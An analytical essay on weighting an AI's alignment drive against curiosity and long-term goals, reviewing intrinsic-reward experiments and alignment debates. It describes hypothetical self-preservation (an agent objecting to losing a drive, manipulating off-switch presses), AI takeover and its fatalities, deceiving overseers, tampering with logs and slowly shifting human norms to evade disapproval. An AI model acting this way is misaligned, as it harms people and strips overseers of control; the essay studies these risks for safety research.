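Here r_E is the task reward, r_I is the bonus and λ is the bonus's weight. The researchers include the bonus only to help the agent earn a high task reward. If the task reward stands in for the alignment drive, the experiments show how an auxiliary drive can distort an objective that designers care about. The comparison is generous to the alignment drive, because a game's score can be measured perfectly and nobody has a perfect detector of human welfare.

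### A reward that looks too small to matter

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. They trained five designs with a memory and one without, ten times each. When the only reward was 1 for finishing, the designs with a memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of tests.

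The researchers then added a reward of about 0.0008 for stepping onto a tile the agent already knew. An agent that collected this reward forever would earn only about 0.16 after discounting, so finishing the path was still by far the best plan. The success rate nevertheless fell to between 2 and 7 percent, probably because the small reward was always available, while a beginner hardly ever earned the reward of 1 for finishing.

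A small penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step did more damage, and every design ended up with a success rate of zero, although an agent that knew the path would never have incurred the penalty. The agents had to take wrong steps to learn the path, but they learned to avoid them. By analogy, an alignment drive that penalised clumsy help could teach a beginner to stay away from people.

Curiosity repaired the damage in both cases. The table gives the results for one of the five memory designs, called RetNet.

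| Reward for the task | Success without a bonus | Success with an exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing | 16% | 56% |
| The same, plus a tiny reward for known tiles | 7% | 55% |
| The same, plus a small penalty for wrong steps | 0% | 55% |
| 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% |

In the last row, the task reward is already frequent and well aimed, and the bonus hurt four of the five memory designs. These results come from small grid worlds, but they suggest that curiosity can help the alignment drive as well as compete with it. If alignment rewards are rare, curiosity may lead the agent to its first ones, provided they lie somewhere curiosity would take it.

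### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for their prediction errors. The agent predicts what will follow its next action, and its reward is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. (In practice they used squared error, which is closely related.) With base-2 logarithms, an event the agent was certain of earns 0, and an event it gave a probability of 1/8 earns 3.

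Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents that never saw the score still outscored a random player in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. The researchers suggest this is because designers build games so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing something new. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, progress didn't reliably bring novelty, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although the reward contained nothing about death, because dying sent them back to an opening they could already predict.

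To show the drive's weak point, the researchers used a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity did not find the reward in any trial, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the reward consistently after training for long enough.

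If the television has eight equally likely channels, an agent that understands it perfectly still earns 3 on average for every press. The agent earns less and less from the rooms as it learns to predict them. The television's curiosity reward therefore never fades, and a one-off penalty deters the agent least in this case. Rewarding learning progress instead of surprise avoids this trap, since an agent makes no progress at predicting random channels. People are also hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise might provoke them to earn more of it, although this is speculation.

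### One weight doesn't suit every task

A curiosity bonus can distract an agent even without a television. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents with and without a bonus on 61 Atari games. The probability that the agent with the bonus scored higher was 0.49, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so the bonus made no clear difference overall. It helped a lot in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, but hurt in games where points are easy to find, such as *James Bond*.

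Retuning didn't find a weight that worked in every game. A bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*. The right weight was hard to guess even for people who knew the games well. Researchers regard *James Bond* as a game that needs little exploration, yet an agent with a bonus larger than its task reward did better there than one with a very small bonus.

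### Making the intended objective a constraint

Chen and colleagues responded by turning the task reward into a constraint. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. If J_E(π) is the total discounted task reward it earns, and J_E+I(π) is the total with the bonus included, the problem is:

maximise J_E+I(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest J_E that any policy can reach

EIPO lets an agent pursue curiosity as long as this doesn't reduce its task reward. The highest possible expected task return, J_E, is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. The curious policy learns from the reward (1 + α)r_E + r_I, where r_E is the task reward and r_I is the curiosity reward. The weight α rises when this policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more. With a step size of 0.01, a shortfall of 20 points raises α by 0.2.

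EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating the task-only agent, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary bonus. But EIPO would be hard to use on an open-ended agent. Researchers can restart a game as often as they want, but an agent living in the world can't go through the same year both with and without its curiosity. The comparison policy would also be dangerous, because it would pursue only the alignment drive. Byrnes expects that an agent moved only by Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them.

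*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, by Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to each action separately. The agent keeps one set of predictions for the task reward and another for the bonus. If an action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour by the task reward, the method limits the bonus for it:

bonus < (V_E − Q_E) + (V_I − γV_I′)

V_E is the task reward the agent normally expects from here, and Q_E is what it expects if it takes this action. V_I and V_I′ are the future bonuses it expects before and after the action. If the action lowers expected task reward by 2 units and leaves expected future bonuses unchanged, the bonus has to stay below 2, so curiosity can't make the agent choose it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a version that phased in the limit scored higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038).

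This method doesn't require the agent's experience to be divided into episodes, so it is probably the best suited of the remedies here to an agent that never stops learning. But its proof assumes accurate predictions and settled behaviour, and a young agent would have neither. If the agent wrongly judged a harmful experiment to be no worse than its usual behaviour, the method wouldn't limit the bonus for that experiment.

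A third method, from Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the weight on curiosity by situation. The agent's total reward is r_E + αβ(s)r_I, where r_E is the task reward, r_I is the curiosity reward, and a small network learns β(s) for each situation s. The network raises β where curiosity tends to come before a high task reward and lowers it elsewhere. Nguyen and Nguyen report faster and steadier learning than with fixed weights on grid-world tasks with rare rewards. If the task reward were an alignment reward, this method would make the agent most curious in the situations that lead to that reward, which presumably involve people. But the network can't learn which situations those are until the agent has earned some alignment rewards.

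### A bonus that cancels out

Potential-based shaping lets the agent have its bonus and then takes it back. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, an unexplored library has a potential of 10, and the street outside has a potential of 0. Walking into the library earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each further step spent there earns 9 − 10 = −1, and walking out earns −10. An agent that goes in and straight out again collects a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. One that stays forever collects 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. The total is always minus the potential of the starting point, so the bonus can't change which plan is best. It affects only the timing, by rewarding the agent for heading somewhere promising before any real reward arrives.

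According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, theorists have related this kind of shaping to starting the agent with different initial value estimates. That fits Byrnes's view that curiosity is needed to get started. The usual curiosity bonuses don't have the required form, but *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes ways to convert them, for example by subtracting the accumulated bonuses at the last step of an episode.

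The subtraction has to make up for discounting, so it becomes very large over long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the start of a 1,000-step episode takes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. When Forbes and colleagues tried this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents never scored a point. An open-ended agent also has no last step at which to subtract the bonuses. Subtracting each bonus after a short delay avoids the very large penalties, but even with the best delay they found, a single step, the agents did worse than with the plain bonus.

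Shaping could also use a potential that tracks novelty and changes as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys such methods and lists as an open question how fast the signal can change without destabilising the learner.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee only keeps the best plan unchanged, which helps an agent that has finished learning and found that plan. Malegaonkar and colleagues' tiny reward for familiar tiles also left the best plan unchanged, yet their agents failed to learn it. A brain-like agent would form its desires while it is still learning, so a guarantee about the end point offers little protection against crowding out.

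### Fading the bonus, and switching curiosity off

The simplest remedy is to shrink the bonus to nothing on a schedule:

r = r_E + ζr_I, with ζ = max(0, 1 − n/C)

Here n counts rounds of training, and C is the round at which the bonus disappears. Chen and colleagues found that a fading bonus beat a constant one across the Atari games, though EIPO beat the fading bonus with a probability of 0.59. One reason may be that the best schedule differs between games. In most of them EIPO explored less over time, but in *Carnival* it explored more again near the end, and the score jumped. Designers of an open-ended agent would have to choose C without knowing when its environment will next become unfamiliar.

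Byrnes suggests that designers can probably turn the curiosity drive off eventually, which amounts to a fading schedule for AGI. In the closest experiment, Forbes and colleagues faded the curiosity bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got rapidly worse as the halfway point approached, and never recovered. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because his claim is about an agent that, unlike a game-playing network, knows a great deal about the world and understands why exploring is useful.

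Suppose the innate reward is switched off when the agent already loves taking machines apart. Each unrewarded experience then removes a tenth of the remaining learned value, as with the mouse and the missing cheese. About half is left after seven experiences and a tenth after 22. So the desire should fade if the agent keeps learning, keeps taking machines apart and gets no other reward for it. Often it will get another reward, since taking machines apart leads to inventions and praise. An agent that stops learning at the switch-off would keep the desire at full strength. An agent that values discovery and foresees losing its interest in it would have a reason to object to the change, which is a problem if its alignment drive is weak.

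On Byrnes's account, the agent would still seek information after the switch-off, but only as a means to whatever else it wants. If it grew up wanting mainly to build and discover things, it will investigate the world for that purpose, and if it came to care about people, it will use the same skills to look after them. The alignment drive would then make up a larger share of the reward, which would help an agent that still spent time with people but wouldn't replace the early experience it missed.

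Byrnes also gives a reason to keep curiosity. He thinks that an innate delight in understanding things, combined with Approval Reward, can grow into pride in being honest and explaining things clearly. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, though he says he is hazy on some of the details. If he is right, an agent that sought information only as a means to other goals might lose this source of honesty, so designers who relied on it would have to leave the curiosity drive on.

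### Developers tune for what they measure

Researchers usually choose the weight of a curiosity bonus by trying several values and keeping the one with the best task score. Nguyen and Nguyen note that performance is highly sensitive to this weight. Similarly, *Count Counts* (2025) scales down an exploration bonus in language model training so that it doesn't overpower the reward for correct answers. In these cases the tuning protects the intended objective because that objective is what the researchers measure.

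An AGI developer would find competence much easier to measure than kindness. Suppose a team tries three weights for the alignment drive and scores each agent on engineering problems. The agent with the lowest weight solves 90 percent of them, while the one with the highest solves 80 percent because it stops to check whether people mind what it is doing. If the team records only engineering scores, it will choose the lowest weight, possibly without anyone deciding that people matter less. The more weights a team can try, the more reliably it will find the one that gives up the most alignment for performance. Byrnes assumes in his 2026 essay that training runs will be cheap and that rival groups will catch up within a year or two, and both would increase the pressure to favor performance.

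Automatic tuning could make this worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO might balance other auxiliary rewards as well as curiosity. The method protects whichever reward the developer assigns to r_E. If that is task performance, and the alignment drive is part of r_I, then α rises whenever concern for people lowers the task score, which reduces the alignment drive's relative weight.

Putting the alignment drive in the r_E slot would reverse the effect, but the tuner would then be maximising the drive's own signal, and an agent that had found a loophole in the drive would score very well. To avoid favouring such agents, developers would need a test, independent of the reward function, of how the agent treats people.

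## How strong does the alignment drive need to be?

Even with a reliable test of how an agent treats people, developers would need to know whether any weight on the alignment drive would let an agent pass it. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that such a weight probably exists, at least for Sympathy Reward. In a dialogue he writes between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist reasons that a positive but arbitrarily weak Sympathy Reward would not change what the agent does, while an arbitrarily strong one would make the agent pursue other people's pleasure and ignore everything else, including their wishes. The optimist concludes that there should be a range of strengths in between at which Sympathy Reward does something important without "crushing everything else".

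The pessimist replies that this isn't conclusive, and that it doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting. The optimist concedes that the setting is an open question. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't unsolvable in principle, but that designers could easily get the balance wrong in practice.

Byrnes makes a similar argument about how much an AGI should care about the future. His favoured plan is an AGI that works out what humanity should do about advanced AI and tells people what it finds. If it cares too much about the future, it will escape human control and deal with the problem itself. If it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what matters. He tentatively believes there is a workable level in between, because some people seem to have it.

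Those people are better evidence than the argument from the two limits because they actually exist, but they have only human powers. Nobody has ever been able to make everyone on Earth blissful by force, so we don't know how many kind people have a level of sympathy that would stay harmless if they had that power.

### Does there have to be a middle?

The optimist's conclusion holds only if the agent's behaviour changes gradually as the weight rises. In the example of the three research plans, the agent instead jumped from ignoring people to devoting itself completely to them as the weight on welfare passed 0.5, and no weight produced the balanced plan.

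Jumps like this matter less when an agent makes many separate choices. Suppose it has a thousand chances to help somebody, each of which means giving up a different amount of curiosity reward. The weight at which it starts to help differs from one choice to the next, and these thresholds are spread out, so the number of people it helps rises smoothly with the weight. Byrnes's argument is fairly good for everyday conduct like this, but weaker for an agent that settles on one large plan for the whole future, because that is a single choice with a single threshold.

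Even if the agent's behavior changes gradually with the weight on its alignment drive, there may be no weight that works. The weight has to be high enough that the agent helps people and low enough that it doesn't override their wishes, but the agent may start overriding them at a lower weight than it needs to start helping. Sympathy Reward may have this problem, because giving people pleasure against their will can be easier than helping them.

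### What goes wrong with too much sympathy

*Social drives 1* describes ways sympathy pushes people towards acts that most of them reject. It gives us some motive to put unhappy people into experience machines (imaginary devices that feed a person pleasant experiences) even if they have said they don't want to go, and to rescue people from struggles they find meaningful. Byrnes thinks it was also part of the motive for lobotomies. At the extreme, an AI might replace humanity with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes says this isn't the worst possible future, but he wants people who prefer an ordinary life to be able to have one.

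Excess sympathy also causes smaller problems. An agent desperate to relieve one person's distress may harm somebody else to do it, or make the person feel better today but leave them worse off later. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy*. A very sympathetic agent is also easy to manipulate, since anyone who can act miserable can get things from it.

A higher weight also magnifies mistakes about who deserves sympathy. If the agent's detectors respond to teddy bears, the agent wastes a little effort on them at a low weight, but at a high weight it might divert resources that people need. A higher weight also makes suffering more unpleasant to think about, which strengthens the agent's motive to ignore it. So turning up Sympathy Reward could make an agent less helpful in some situations.

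### Balancing sympathy against approval

Byrnes wants to balance Sympathy Reward with Approval Reward, rather than solve this by finding the perfect weight for Sympathy Reward alone. He thinks Approval Reward is what usually stops people from acting on sympathy against someone's wishes. It also makes people less inclined to look away from suffering, because they enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate.

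An example with invented numbers shows what the second drive does. An agent doing research notices that somebody is unhappy, and it has four options.

| Plan | Curiosity reward given up | Person's pleasure | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretend to help | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Really help | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Drug the person against their wishes | 2 | 20 | −10 |

If s is the weight on Sympathy Reward, a is the weight on Approval Reward and curiosity has a weight of 1, each plan scores:

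(s × pleasure) + (a × approval) − curiosity given up

With no Approval Reward (a = 0), the agent carries on with its research when s is below 0.1 and drugs the person when s is above it. No value of s makes it really help, because drugging produces more pleasure and takes less effort, even though both of the optimist's premises are true of this agent.

With a = 1, pretending scores 4, really helping scores 10s − 1, and drugging scores 20s − 12. The agent pretends to help if s is below 0.5, really helps if s is between 0.5 and 1.1, and drugs the person if s is higher. So the counterweight creates the range that Byrnes hopes for. In general, the agent really helps when:

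0.5 < s < 1.5a − 0.4

The alignment drive's strength has a lower limit because an AGI gives up more curiosity reward by really helping than by pretending to help. The upper limit depends on Approval Reward, and if a is 0.6 or less, no strength satisfies both limits.

A designer can predict little about what this agent will do from the combined weight of its two prosocial drives. The weights add up to 1.8 in each of these cases, but the agent helps the person when s = 0.8 and a = 1, drugs them when s = 1.3 and a = 0.5, and only pretends to help when s = 0.3 and a = 1.5.

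The range also moves as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose an agent with s = 0.8 and a = 1 passes every test, then invents a drug that gives twice as much pleasure. Drugging now scores 20 and helping still scores 7, so the agent starts drugging people even though its weights haven't changed. No other value of s would fix this while a stays at 1. If people disapproved twice as strongly of the new drug, a range would reopen between 0.5 and 0.7, a third as wide as before. The approval signal therefore has to adjust to whatever the agent learns to do to people.

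Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two together harder still. Too much Approval Reward is dangerous because it can teach an agent to lie and cheat for approval. No weight guarantees that the agent will learn to take pride in being honest instead.

He would probably set the enemy streams of the proposed compassion/spite circuit to zero, but he isn't sure. Part of the circuit works by briefly simulating what another person feels, and an agent that lacked a major human emotion might do that badly. The agent might therefore need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

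### What a very small weight buys

At the other end of the scale, it helps to distinguish a weight of zero from a small one. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about the zero case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Every feature uses limited resources, so they can't all increase without limit, and each has a minimum level. The agent keeps improving the world according to its objective.

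If this process settles down, every feature that the objective omits ends up at its minimum, because the agent can cut back any omitted feature that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, losing one feature has to hurt so much that no amount of the others makes up for it.

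An agent with an alignment drive of weight zero fits this model if its other drives can always use more resources. The agent doesn't need to dislike people for the result to hold. The theorem assumes that every feature uses up resources, though. While an agent depends on people to run its power stations, keeping them healthy gains it at least as many resources as it uses, so the theorem doesn't apply. It would start to apply when the agent could run the power stations itself.

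The theorem does not directly apply when the weight on people's welfare is small but positive, since their welfare is then part of the objective. The outcome depends on how quickly the agent's returns diminish. Suppose it divides its resources between research (x) and people (y), and its weight on people is 0.01.

| What the agent maximises | People get, out of 100 units | People get, out of 1,000,000 units |
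|---|---|---|
| x + 0.01y | 0 | 0 |
| ln x + 0.01 ln y | 0.99 | 9,901 |
| x + 0.01 ln y | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first row, a unit spent on research is always worth more than a unit spent on people, so a small weight gives the same result as no weight. In the second, the agent gets diminishing returns on research, and people receive about 1 percent of its resources. In the third, only the returns on people diminish, and people get the same hundredth of a unit however rich the agent becomes.

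The third case gets worse as the agent improves. If it learns to do 100 times as much research with each unit, people's allocation falls to a ten-thousandth of a unit. If they need one unit to survive, the weight on their welfare has to be at least 1 before the improvement and at least 100 after it. So the lower end of the workable range can also rise with capability, unless the competing drives have diminishing returns too. A curiosity drive that fades might have them, but a drive to increase a bank balance wouldn't.

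Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep updating an agent's objective instead of trying to write down a complete one in advance. This could help an agent with a well-placed but badly weighted alignment drive, provided it lets people make the updates.

### Would slight concern be enough to spare humanity?

Some researchers think a very small weight would be enough to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of a powerful AI's resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It would want the Sun's energy and could use the living things on Earth as fuel, and people might build a rival AI. Horses became much rarer once cars replaced them, and those that remain are there mostly because some people like them.

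Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion by perhaps a month. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would therefore outweigh the gain in resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that we are fairly sure don't exist. Since preferences seem to form in messy ways, he thinks an AI could easily end up with a slight concern for the civilization that built it.

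Christiano still gives about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause than a war between AI systems, a weak AI that kills people to win control, or an AI that has some particular use for Earth. He also says he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilization, which merely staying alive wouldn't achieve.

Soares holds that making an AI that cares about people even a tiny bit after it has become extremely capable and reflected on its values is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He accepts that an AI may well care slightly about something resembling people, but he expects it to act on this by making an improved copy. Similarly, people who love nature might want to remove the suffering of wild animals if they could, and the result would no longer be the nature they set out to preserve. A slight concern for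 happy people has the same weakness, since an AI may find something that counts as a happy person and takes fewer resources to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, has argued that we can't expect an AI to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he could easily afford it. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument that the AI would probably care a little about sparing people.

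Yudkowsky and Soares address that case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI that has all of our values at a low weight from one that has only some of them, or distorted versions. The first might give us something pleasant after satisfying its other desires. They predict neither, since they doubt that an AI would come to care about people at all, but they use examples of the second to show how a slight concern could go wrong. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. One that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or it might count worms as people and build a paradise for them. An AI's other preferences would also interfere with its concern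 for people, much as ours do when we decide which animals to protect.

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano said that this makes ordinary kindness sound more exotic than it is. Most people who found that another species hated their help would try something else. He thinks that caring about somebody's preferences includes checking with them, and that avoiding killing them doesn't require a perfect theory of their deeper values. Soares has granted that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, those now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

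The disagreement with Christiano is mostly about how precisely an AI's concern for people has to be aimed. An alignment drive with a low weight on respect for people's wishes might therefore do more good than one with a high weight on their measured pleasure. Humans are the only minds we have seen with slight kindness towards weaker creatures, and human kindness comes from drives that nobody has yet copied. Christiano's optimism depends on other training processes producing something similar.

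More recent writing has concentrated on how much an AI would lose by keeping people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that it would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. An extremely small motivation to do so might therefore prevent most deaths from that expansion, but Greenblatt thinks it probably wouldn't do much to prevent deaths from the other causes he considers.

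In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI would often be able to spare people with little sacrifice of its other goals. He expects people to fight back, so he thinks it unlikely that industry would kill them incidentally while they did nothing about it. He guesses that a takeover would end in either relatively few deaths or extinction, though he calls the subject highly speculative. If he is right, sparing people would conflict most with the AI's other goals during the takeover, when people threatened its plans. An alignment drive strong enough to protect people once the fighting was over could be far too weak to protect them during it.

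### Settling for good enough

These arguments are easier for the designer to deal with if the alignment drive doesn't have to produce ideal behaviour. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) proposes a standard he calls bounded alignment. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for a satisfactory choice because they can't compute the best one. An agent meets the standard if almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it finds its behaviour almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal. Minai thinks we should ask no more of AGI than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals.

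Minai argues that designers have to trade safety against usefulness, and that a useful agent will always give up some safety. An agent that can cope with the real world needs autonomy, imagination and drives of its own, including curiosity and self-preservation. Even a robot waiter would need them, or it would keep asking for instructions. But the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. This is a general argument and not a proof, since he doesn't show that every gain in ability has to reduce safety.

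The standard widens Byrnes's range. An agent whose help was sometimes half-hearted could pass, so the weight on Sympathy Reward could be lower. The upper limit would hardly move, because almost nobody would find being drugged by force acceptable.

The word "almost" is harder to accept for a powerful agent than for a dog. If an agent makes 1,000 choices a day that affect people and one in 10,000 is unacceptable, it does something unacceptable every ten days on average. Minai expects millions or even billions of independent agents, and a million such agents would do 100,000 unacceptable things a day. That might be tolerable if they were all rude remarks, but the definition doesn't limit how bad the exceptions can be, and a single one could be irreversible.

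Minai also doubts that the initial settings would last. An agent that learns throughout a long life could gradually lose its good behaviour as new experience dilutes what its makers put in, or it could abandon that behaviour deliberately. He would give the agent innate traits that make it easier to align and teach it values in stages from the beginning, as people house-train a puppy before its choices become complicated. He says that even this could fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people, and that if AGI agents became much more intelligent than us, we might have no more control over their attitudes than chimpanzees have over ours.

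## Could long-term goals win even if the alignment drive is strong?

Even if learning goes well and the agent strongly wants to respect people's wishes, it will still want other things, and it will look for plans that satisfy all its desires at once. Some of these plans will be what its designers hoped for, such as a research project that people are happy to approve. Others will satisfy only the letter of the alignment desire. For example, a salesman who hates lying but wants the sale can mislead a customer with true statements. Hating lying twice as much wouldn't stop him, and the cleverer he is, the less his dislike of lying gets in his way.

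### Wanting an outcome and wanting to act a certain way

Byrnes thinks whether long-term goals win depends on what kinds of desire the agent has. A consequentialist desire is about the state of the world after a plan is finished, usually long after. A non-consequentialist desire can depend on anything else, including what the agent does while carrying out the plan. For example, an agent researching malaria could have a consequentialist desire for the disease to disappear and a non-consequentialist desire to be honest with its colleagues during the research.

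*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) explains the difference with an example from Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. If he cares only about which pizza he ends up eating, he is wasting his money. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that an agent with goals about the future must choose consistently or fall short of those goals. But if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is buying cheap entertainment.

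The distinction matters for safety because of instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different long-term goals tend to have the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. These reasons are weak when the goal is 15 seconds away, and they hardly apply to an agent that cares only about what it is doing right now.

Goals about people's approval can be dangerous too. Suppose designers ask an AGI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and its only goal is for them to be pleased with the answer soon afterwards. It will try to convince them whether or not the plan is correct. Byrnes thinks a goal of pleasing them in the long run would be even worse, since the AGI could achieve it by taking over the world and brainwashing them.

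Byrnes would keep long-term goals in the AI despite this risk, because he agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI without them would be too weak. He expects that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI that pursues long-term goals, and he wants a safe AI that can help with that problem by inventing technologies or doing original alignment research. He thinks such work requires an agent that sets and pursues its own intermediate goals. So he wants the agent to have both kinds of desire, as people do.

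### A paperclip maximiser that accepts correction

Byrnes sketches an agent with a deliberately silly long-term goal, making paperclips. It scores each plan on how well the plan fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and chooses a plan that does well on both. He hopes the agent would be corrigible in the narrow sense that it would let people switch it off and would repair the switch if it broke, but wouldn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to press it.

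The word "remain" is essential because a concept like "the humans will end up in control" would let the agent seize power now and hand it back later. The table uses invented scores out of 10 and gives paperclips and control equal weight.

| Plan | Paperclips | End up in control | Remain in control | Average using "end up" | Average using "remain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a factory under human supervision | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
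| Seize power, then return it after a century | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

To apply "remain in control", the agent has to judge the whole course of a plan. Byrnes compares the concept to "going to the football game", which covers getting there, the game itself and what you expect afterwards. People can easily tell whether a plan fits such a concept, and he expects AGIs will be able to as well.

One commenter objected that "remain in control" is also about the future, since it means that people are in control at every future moment. This is partly a dispute about definitions, but either way, a desire for people to remain in control rules out a temporary takeover only if the agent cares about what happens during the plan.

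Another commenter pointed out that the future contains records of the past, so an agent could care about how the future comes about by caring about what a logbook will eventually contain. Byrnes replied that an agent would tamper with the logbook if it could. If the logbook were perfectly secure, it would just be a way of giving the agent a desire about the whole history.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent would have to learn the concept of human control, and it might learn a crude version. Suppose a third plan lets people keep their votes and offices, but the agent controls everything they hear. This plan scores 9 for paperclips and, under the crude concept, 10 for control. The supervised factory also scores 10 for control but makes fewer paperclips, so the third plan wins unless paperclips get no weight at all, and only a better concept of control would help.

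The off switch raises a similar problem. An agent may want it to be true that whenever people press the switch, the agent turns off. As a commenter noted, it can satisfy this desire by manipulating whether they press the switch. Designers want an agent that would turn off if people tried to turn it off, and the agent can't make that true by ensuring they never try.

Byrnes considers it a hard open question how the agent would learn these concepts. He suggests that the agent could notice when a plan leads somewhere so strange that the ideas making up a concept no longer fit together, and then rate the plan lower or ask people what they meant. He also suggests combining several concepts, such as "I'm being helpful" and "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". Even with these measures, the agent might still see nothing strange about a plan that scores highly on its concepts.

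An agent that cares about both paperclips and human control will also make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips. Byrnes accepts that an AI that wants people to flourish is at a competitive disadvantage against one that is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from rusting.

### Changing the norms a little at a time

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* applies the worry to an agent with both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward gives it a long-term desire for a world full of pleasure, perhaps ending in hedonium. Approval Reward leads it to respect society's norms, which forbid turning people into hedonium. Byrnes's pessimist expects the agent to bring about that outcome anyway by gradually shifting the norms, possibly without intending to.

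Byrnes compares this to the nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI alignment. When designers block a plan, an agent that still has the same goal will pick the most similar plan they didn't block. Here the norms block a sudden change, and the nearest alternative is a slow one.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a stronger drive might not prevent this. Say that hedonium is 100 units away from what people accept today, that people get used to each change before the next one, and that their disapproval of a change is the square of its size. Large changes then cause outrage, while small ones hardly register. If the agent takes n equal steps, the total disapproval is:

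n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n

If an agent wants to make a change of size 100, and the disapproval for each step equals the square of its size, then a single leap draws 10,000 units of disapproval, a hundred equal steps draw 100 in total, and 10,000 steps draw only 1. If designers make the agent ten times as sensitive to disapproval, it can take ten times as many steps and face the same total penalty as before, so a patient enough agent can get around any weight. If disapproval were proportional to the size of a change, the total would be 100 however many steps the agent took, and going slowly would gain it nothing. The problem therefore depends on people barely reacting to small changes.

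The optimist replies that the pessimist has assumed the agent's respect for norms is short-sighted. An agent clever enough to steer a culture could notice that its behaviour was gradually shifting people's judgement. If it really respected their norms, it would count this against the plan. In the example, it would judge the 100-unit change as a whole, so dividing the change into smaller steps wouldn't make the plan seem any better.

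The pessimist answers that the shift needn't be conscious, since human culture has changed greatly as people followed local incentives with little forethought. The optimist thinks this is a poor comparison because nobody was in charge of human culture, whereas Byrnes is mostly thinking of a single superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could look ahead.

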